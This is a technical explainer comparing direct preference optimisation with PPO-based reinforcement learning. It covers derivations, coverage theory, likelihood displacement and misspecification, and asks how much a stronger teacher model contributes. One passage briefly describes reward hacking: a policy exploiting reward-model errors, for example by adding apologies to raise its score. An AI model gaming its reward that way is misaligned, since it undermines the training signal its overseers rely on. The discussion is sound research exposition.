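# Direct preference optimisation compared with PPO: does DPO match reinforcement learning without a stronger teacher?

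## How DPO and PPO learn from preferences, and what "without a stronger teacher" means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Both are used in the last part of training. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example answers and preferences until it behaves like an assistant.

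PPO is the older method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their human evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replacing the reinforcement learning with a single classification-style loss. They reported results at least as good as PPO's on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO needed little compute and spread quickly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

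DPO's popularity is weak evidence that it matches PPO, though. Many of the models behind its reputation also learned from GPT-4, a much stronger model that wrote or ranked some of their training answers. Their high scores could come from the DPO loss or from GPT-4's help. Following one preference through each method helps to separate the two.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. A polite answer advises the student to acknowledge the delay, explain it and name a new deadline, and includes a short draft. A curt answer begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

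### The PPO route

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the student's question, the example is the polite answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens. SFT does not use the curt answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts.

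The developer then samples several answers to each prompt, typically from the SFT model, and a labeller, who can be a person or another model, decides which is better. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contains a fair amount of noise before training starts.

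To learn from pairs, the developer needs some link between a quality score and a choice. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the probability that one answer beats another depend on the difference:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

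Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the polite answer has a reward of 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so a labeller should pick the polite answer about 82% of the time. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt matters.

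A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula above. The trained model can score answers that no labeller has read, but it is an imperfect substitute for labellers. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues had 72% accuracy in predicting the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 70% for other labellers.

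Only now does reinforcement learning begin. Its goal fits in one formula:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers over a set of prompts $D$. The second is the KL penalty, in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

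PPO pursues this goal in a loop:

1. The model in training generates an answer to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no labels.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The KL penalty lowers the reward wherever the model gives a token more probability than the reference model does.
4. A further network, the value model, estimates at every token how much reward to expect from there on. The gap between what the answer earned and that estimate is the token's advantage.
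5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. PPO clips the update, so that there is no gain from pushing a token's probability far beyond what it was when the model generated the answer.

The updated model generates the next batch of answers. If it now suggests visiting the professor's office, an answer that isn't in any of the preference pairs, the reward model scores that answer too, and the next update uses the score.

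The penalty in step 3 is small for any one token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, mostly set $\beta$ to 0.05. With that setting, if the model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty is $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035 of reward. Over hundreds of tokens this adds up. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If apologetic answers often won in its training data, the reward model might score an answer with five apologies above an answer with one, and the model could raise its reward by apologising more. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking, among the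 standing difficulties of the reinforcement-learning stage.

### The DPO route

DPO starts from the same SFT model and the same kind of pairs, and then needs neither a reward model nor a sampling loop. It minimises one loss over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

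All symbols except $s$ are defined above. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference pairs. The shift $s(x,y)$ compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss falls as the polite answer's shift increases relative to the curt answer's. Each shift times $\beta$ acts as a reward, so the loss looks like the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward model removed. The next section derives the loss from the PPO objective and states the assumptions.

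At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both shifts are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the polite answer and halves that of the curt one, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693)$, about 0.14, and the loss drops only to 0.626. To bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9, the ratio between the two probabilities has to shift by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Modest shifts at each token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A larger $\beta$ would reach the same value of $\sigma$ with less movement, so $\beta$ still limits drift from the reference model, although DPO has no separate penalty term.

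The size of each update depends on how wrong the model's current ordering is, so a pair changes the model most when the curt answer has gained more probability than the polite one. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that the model's output could degenerate. The loss also constrains only the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the curt answer's probability falls further. Lambert describes this as common in practice.

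In this form DPO trains offline, on a set of answers fixed before training begins, while PPO trains online, on new answers sampled from the model as it changes. Ivison and colleagues point out that both methods used the same amount of labelled data when run on one dataset, because the PPO reward model had learned from the same pairs that DPO trained on. The DPO loss can also be used online if a developer samples new answers from the current model, has a labeller rank them, and applies the loss to those. An ordinary comparison of DPO with PPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the answers.

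### Memory, sampling and tuning

A standard PPO run uses four networks: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, even though its estimates are used only during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the value model and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers sampled from the same prompt.

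DPO needs two networks, the model being trained and a reference model, but only the first has to stay in memory during training. Since the preference pairs never change, the developer can run the reference model over them once, store the probabilities and unload it. Lambert says this halves peak memory use. PPO can't do this because it generates new answers throughout training, and the reference model has to process each one.

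Sampling makes the larger difference in training time. Ivison and colleagues found that generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. With about 60,000 pairs and 13 billion parameters in both the model and the reward model, PPO took three days on a large pod of Google's TPU chips, and training the reward model took roughly another ten hours. DPO took nine hours on the same dataset. Generating answers in larger batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but some answers came from a slightly outdated copy of the model, and the average score across their benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

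PPO also has more settings that can go wrong. Ivison and colleagues had to lower $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 to get the best results from a larger reward model, and training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the model collapse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one parameter in the advantage calculation was left at the default value used in most open-source versions. A badly tuned PPO run makes DPO look good by comparison. DPO is easier to tune, but it needs surprisingly low learning rates, and by Lambert's account the field took months to find that out. Ivison and colleagues adopted a known DPO recipe, which worked across varied datasets without much adjustment.

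### Where a stronger model can take part

Neither loss depends on who wrote the answers or who chose between them. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with people ranking pairs of answers sampled from the reference model, but add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. Other models often write the answers in those datasets and often rank them too. Lambert notes that in most of the popular ones, a frontier model picks the winner. Training on another model's output is called distillation, and the other model, usually a stronger one, is the teacher.

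In the student's case, GPT-4 could enter training at three points. It could write the polite answer used as an SFT example. It could write the polite answer in a preference pair, where DPO will push the model towards GPT-4's wording. Or it could just pick the polite answer over the curt one, when the model in training had written both. A written answer passes on hundreds of tokens of phrasing, facts and structure, whereas a ranking passes on a single choice, though tens of thousands of choices can still convey a good deal about GPT-4's preferences.

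PPO can also benefit from a stronger teacher, but in a slightly different way. If GPT-4 ranked the pairs, PPO learns from those rankings through the reward model. If GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers, DPO directly raises the probability of that text, while PPO uses it only to fit the reward model and then trains on responses the model generates itself. A dataset full of GPT-4's answers may therefore help one method more than the other, even though both use the same data.

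GPT-4 often has a fourth role after training, as the judge that compares the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. Judging does not make GPT-4 a teacher, but it can overrate a model that learned from GPT-4. Ivison and colleagues saw this when they weakened the KL penalty in PPO runs whose reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, rose, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell.

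"Without a stronger teacher" can mean at least three things. "Stronger" means stronger than the model being trained, so people, weaker models and the model itself are allowed as teachers under each meaning.

| Level | Stronger model writes SFT answers | Stronger model writes answers in the pairs | Stronger model ranks the pairs | Stronger model judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none of its answers in the pairs | allowed | no | allowed | allowed |
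| 2: none of its rankings either | allowed | no | no | allowed |
| 3: none of its output at any stage | no | no | no | allowed |

In a common set-up, the SFT model answers each prompt twice and GPT-4 picks the better answer, which meets only level 1. Using a reward model to choose instead does not meet level 2 if that model was trained on GPT-4's rankings. Level 2 requires human labellers, a reward model trained on their choices, or a check such as a program's test cases. Level 3 also rules out prompts and SFT examples written by a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues note that the expert who writes the SFT examples is typically a person but sometimes GPT-4.

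Level 3 is hard to meet and easy to overlook. The SFT model is the starting point and reference model for both methods, and it often generates the answer pairs as well, so anything it learned from GPT-4 reappears in answers that count as its own. This matters less for comparing DPO with PPO, because both runs start from the same SFT model, but it matters a great deal for the claim that DPO can improve a model without outside help.

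The distinction matters little to many developers, because they train small models and can have a better model rank answers cheaply. Lambert estimates that a preference from a frontier model costs less than a cent, while one from a person costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. A developer training the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to write or rank answers, so the preferences have to come from people, the model itself, weaker models or automatic checks. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and that people remain essential at the limits of what models can do.

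Preference pairs from weaker models may still improve a stronger one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proves, for the much simpler case of logistic regression, that training on pairs from two models of unequal quality will usually improve a third, even beyond the better of the two. The training signal comes from the difference between the answers, so neither answer has to be as good as what the model being trained can already produce. In experiments on language models, the quality gap strongly predicted the gain until the benefit levelled off.

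## How the DPO loss follows from the PPO objective, and where the equivalence fails

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by rearranging the objective that PPO maximises, and under ideal conditions both methods produce the same model. Most of the later disagreement is about these conditions, several of which fail when the model is a neural network and the data is a finite set of preference pairs.

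### From the objective to the loss

The derivation takes one prompt at a time and allows the model any set of probabilities that sums to 1. With the KL penalty written out as an average over the model's own answers, the objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

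$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator, added up over all answers, does not come to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

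The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy (a policy is the model's distribution over answers). It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

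Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Zeng and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{102}$ different answers of 20 tokens. PPO gets round this by sampling. DPO gets round it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

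The intractable term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The optimal policy therefore predicts how often labellers will choose each answer. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts it to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. This gives exactly the loss in the previous section. The reward in this loss, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the model and the reference, is often called the implicit reward.

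Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution loses no generality. Every reward function differs from some policy's implicit reward by at most a constant for each prompt, and adding such a constant does not change the optimal policy. Their proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero.

### Two answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The better answer gets a weight of $0.5 \times e^{1/0.5}$, about 3.69, and the worse one a weight of 0.5. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the optimal policy's probabilities, about 0.88 and 0.12.

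PPO would look for this policy by trial and error. The unchanged model gets an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always giving the better answer gets a reward of 1, minus a KL penalty of $0.5 \times \log 2$, about 0.35, for a total of 0.65. The 0.88/0.12 policy gets 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.72, and no other mixture does better.

DPO sees no rewards, only choices. If labellers follow Bradley-Terry, the better answer wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73% of the time. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so with plenty of data the loss is:

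$$-0.73 \log \sigma(0.5\,u) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-0.5\,u), \qquad u = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{better})}{\pi_\theta(\text{worse})}$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted choice rate matches the labellers' actual rate, which happens at $0.5\,u = 1$. Then $u = 2$ and the better answer has probability 0.88, which is the PPO optimum. The trained model picks the better answer more often than the labellers do because $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 1$, it would have matched their rate of 73%.

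DPO can infer the size of the reward gap only because 27% of choices go the "wrong" way. If the better answer won every time, the loss would become $-\log \sigma(0.5\,u)$, which keeps falling as $u$ grows, and DPO would push the worse answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. In a dataset that labels each pair once, every pair looks perfectly consistent on its own, and the noise appears only across many similar prompts. A reward model fitted to perfectly consistent labels has the same problem, as its scores drift apart without limit. But the scores are still finite when training stops, so the KL penalty in the PPO stage still limits how far the policy moves.

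Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and the reward-model route have the same objective if and only if the optimal policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability in every pair. That condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the worse answer. If the reference probabilities in the example are changed to 0.05 for the better answer and 0.95 for the worse one, the optimal policy becomes 0.28 and 0.72, so the condition fails. But DPO trained on labels that favour the better answer 73% of the time also stops at 0.28 and 0.72. The two methods are still equivalent here, so the "only if" seems to require labels without noise. The objection does identify a problem with both methods, which is that a KL-penalised optimum can still give the worse answer the higher probability if the starting model was bad enough. A falling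 DPO loss won't reveal this.

### What the equivalence assumes

Outside a two-answer example, the two routes agree only if:

- there are enough preferences, generated by the Bradley-Terry model, to pin down the reward differences;
- the pairs cover the answers that the trained model might give;
- the language model can represent $\pi^*$, and the reward model can represent the true reward;
- the PPO run actually finds the optimum.

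Real preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's choices can be cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), which no single score per answer can reproduce. This hardly affects the comparison between DPO and PPO, because standard PPO reward models also assume Bradley-Terry.

The last condition can favour DPO. In the sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when the researchers tuned PPO further and trained it directly on the classifier's scores. Since both methods have the same optimum in theory, this result shows that PPO did not reach it, at least in that implementation.

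### The counterexample of Xu and colleagues

The best-known theoretical case against DPO concerns the second condition. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compare the set of all policies that PPO could reach after fitting a reward model to a dataset with the set of all policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO could not reach.

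Half of the proof follows from the derivation above. A policy that PPO reaches is optimal for some reward model that fits the data as well as possible. Its implicit reward is that reward model, up to a shift, so it also minimises the DPO loss. For the other half they need a policy that minimises the DPO loss and that PPO could never produce, and they build one with three answers and a single preference pair:

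| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Role in the data | chosen | rejected | absent |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is. DPO can therefore give probability 0.9 to an answer that appears nowhere in the data. PPO can't do this when the reference model gives that answer zero probability, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor.

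The example depends heavily on that zero, which breaks the condition in Rafailov and colleagues' proof. Raheja and Pochhi note that the implicit reward is undefined for an answer with zero reference probability. A language model's softmax gives every token at least a tiny probability, so real reference models don't contain such zeros. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) also object, in *The Importance of Online Data*, that the example lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, and that a pair in which one answer always wins implies an unbounded reward.

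If the reference policy instead gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally, with $\beta$ still at 0.5 and $y_1$ beating $y_2$ in 73% of comparisons, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. A policy that gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.088, 0.012 and 0.9 therefore still minimises the loss, and its implicit reward for $y_3$ is about 3.1 higher than for $y_1$. But no pair contains $y_3$, so a reward model could make the same error and fit the data equally well, and PPO with that reward model would also put 0.9 on $y_3$. Once every reference probability is above zero, the two sets are the same except for policies that give some answer a probability of exactly zero.

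So the theorem doesn't establish that DPO has more bad solutions than PPO in realistic cases. When the data leaves the probability of $y_3$ open, PPO's result depends on the score the reward model gives $y_3$. If the score is halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ a probability of about 0.65%, less than it started with. If the score is far too high, the model will sample $y_3$ more often, but each increase will add to the KL penalty.

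Under DPO, the result depends on how a change to $y_1$ and $y_2$ affects $y_3$ in the network. If each answer has its own adjustable score, gradient descent raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. The probability of $y_3$ then also ends at about 0.65%. Training would not find the bad policy in this case, even though that policy minimises the loss, but it might if the network shares parameters between answers.

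Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight possible answers to each, and small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the optimal policy. This is better evidence than the theorem because the unseen answers started with some probability under the reference policy. However, a task this small can only show that the problem is possible. PPO also beat DPO in their language-model experiments, which a later section covers.

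### Coverage

Song and colleagues put the problem with missing answers in a more general form. Their analysis assumes that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model, and it asks how much more often a trained model could give an answer than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need this bound for every possible policy (global coverage) to guarantee reaching the optimum. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it is enough that the bound holds for policies within some KL distance of the reference model (local coverage), because PPO computes the penalty on answers newly sampled from the model and can keep the model within that distance. They also show that the KL divergence of a DPO-trained model can be infinite when coverage is partial, because DPO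 computes log-ratios only on the answers in its dataset.

Global coverage is a very strong condition because it must hold for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference model's least likely answer. $C$ therefore has to be at least as large as the number of possible answers, which means at least $10^{102}$ for the 20-token answers above. A softmax model technically satisfies the condition, but a constant that large makes the guarantee useless.

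Local coverage does not fully protect PPO either. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a KL distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference model may still raise an answer's probability by a factor as large as $\exp(\varepsilon / \pi(y \mid x))$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an answer that the policy gives 10% of the time, the factor could be about 22,000. Reward model errors on such an answer would hardly show up in the training data but would matter a lot once the policy gave that answer more often.

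These worst-case results show that DPO has no guarantee without broad coverage, not that it usually fails. They suggest that it is more likely to fail when the answers in the dataset are unlike those the trained model will write.

### When both answers lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for the drop in a chosen answer's probability that can occur as the DPO loss falls. It calls the displacement benign when the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

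They made the setting as simple as they could. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on ten randomly selected prompts, one prompt per run. The table gives the average of the largest fall in each run.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
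|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless, since the model still agrees but spells it differently. In the other rows, training on two tokens with similar meanings gave probability to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Limited model capacity and competition between training examples cannot explain this, because there was only one prompt and each answer was one token long.

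They explain this geometrically. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each token by multiplying this vector by the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two token vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining difference can point in an unexpected direction.

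Suppose each token has a two-entry vector whose first entry runs from negation to agreement, with "No" at $(-2,\ 0.5)$, "Never" at $(-3,\ 0)$ and "Yes" at $(2,\ 0)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1,\ 0.5)$. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by $-1.75$, that of "Never" by $-3$ and that of "Yes" by $+2$. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which raises the score of "No" again, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

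For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at each position of the chosen answer and of the rejected one, giving $H_c$ and $H_r$, and define a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Pairs with a high CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score contributed most to the displacement in the datasets examined. This displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. When DPO was used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, it lowered the refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

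A falling probability can be desirable, though. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the dataset compares only the second answer with the third, both should become less likely, and a model that generalises well would shift the lost probability to the first. Song and colleagues argue formally that when the pairs contain only mediocre answers, this fall is desirable for both DPO and reinforcement learning, provided that the network extrapolates to the better answer. But only PPO checks the result, by sampling and scoring the answers that gain probability.

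### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't raise the probability of one answer without affecting others, and it may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, where closeness is weighted by how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The resulting policy can be worse than the reference model, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

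The proof uses three answers, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make $a_1$ more likely only by making $a_2$, the best answer, less likely. Nearly all comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Labellers prefer $a_1$ in 73% of them, and DPO matches that rate by increasing $\theta$. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ ends near 0.1 and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would move $\theta$ to about $-0.05$ and raise the average to about 2.02.

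DPO fails here even though the reference model is uniform, which makes coverage as good as it can be ($C = 3$). Good coverage is therefore not sufficient when the model is too restricted. But the failure also requires a lopsided dataset. Sampling from this reference model would produce equal numbers of all three comparisons, and DPO would then move $\theta$ in the right direction.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to account for the part of the reward that the model can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on the exam-style questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Changing the loss alone produced a large gain, but they did not run PPO, so the result doesn't show how DPO compares with reinforcement learning.

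A restricted reward model harms PPO instead. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method does better under each combination of policy and reward-model restrictions, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They scored each method by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
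|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach it | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Language model cannot** | The reward-model route does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both models have the same limitations |

When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimal policy, DPO can't always match PPO, even if it trains on new answers sampled from the current policy. If the reward model and policy are equally limited, DPO trained on such answers can outperform PPO.

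Shi and colleagues consider the bottom-left case more likely than the top-right one at equal model size, because the language model's task is harder. A reward model only scores a finished answer, while a language model has to adjust the probability of each token according to everything that might follow it. In the student's email from the previous section, the target probability of beginning with "You" rather than "Just" depends on the rewards of all the continuations the reference model might write after each word, and on how likely it is to write them. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how often large models fall into either case.

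Their experiments created each case deliberately, using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and another network as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers, the reward-model route performed better. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO performed better. DPO used newly generated answers in these runs, so the experiments did not test its usual offline form.

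They also attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' results to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did worse than DPO in the sentiment comparison even with the true reward.

### How many preferences each route needs

With limited data, both routes make estimation errors, and theory can compare how fast these shrink. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and the policy depends on $d_P$ features. With $n$ pairs, and leaving out a term for the KL penalty that both share, the loss in true reward is of the order of:

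$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\;\text{for the reward-model route}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\;\text{for DPO}$$

If the developer sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the DPO error becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison depends on the number of features. If the policy has four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about four times as many pairs as the reward-model route to reach the same error. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the reward-model route keeps a constant error however much data it gets, while DPO can reduce its extra error by adjusting $\beta$.

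Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the reward model and the language model have the same number of features, $d$. They assume that only $k$ of these features affect the reward, which allows the reward model to reach a squared error of about $k \log d / n$. The language model's target mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities, which destroys the sparsity, so its error can't fall faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 50 of which affect the reward, $k \log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as much data as the language model if the constants were equal.

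The proof covers two-token answers and a reward estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical at scale. For a practical estimator, the proven error bound is about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. The lower bound for DPO also begins to apply at that point. The theorem therefore shows that a gap can exist, but not that ordinary reward-model training benefits from it.

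They tested for the effect by training the same GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs about safety and general quality, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the data shrank, the reward model ranked answers better than DPO's implicit reward did on both kinds of preference. The comparison measured only ranking, and PPO benefits from better ranking only if its sampling loop turns the scores into better answers.

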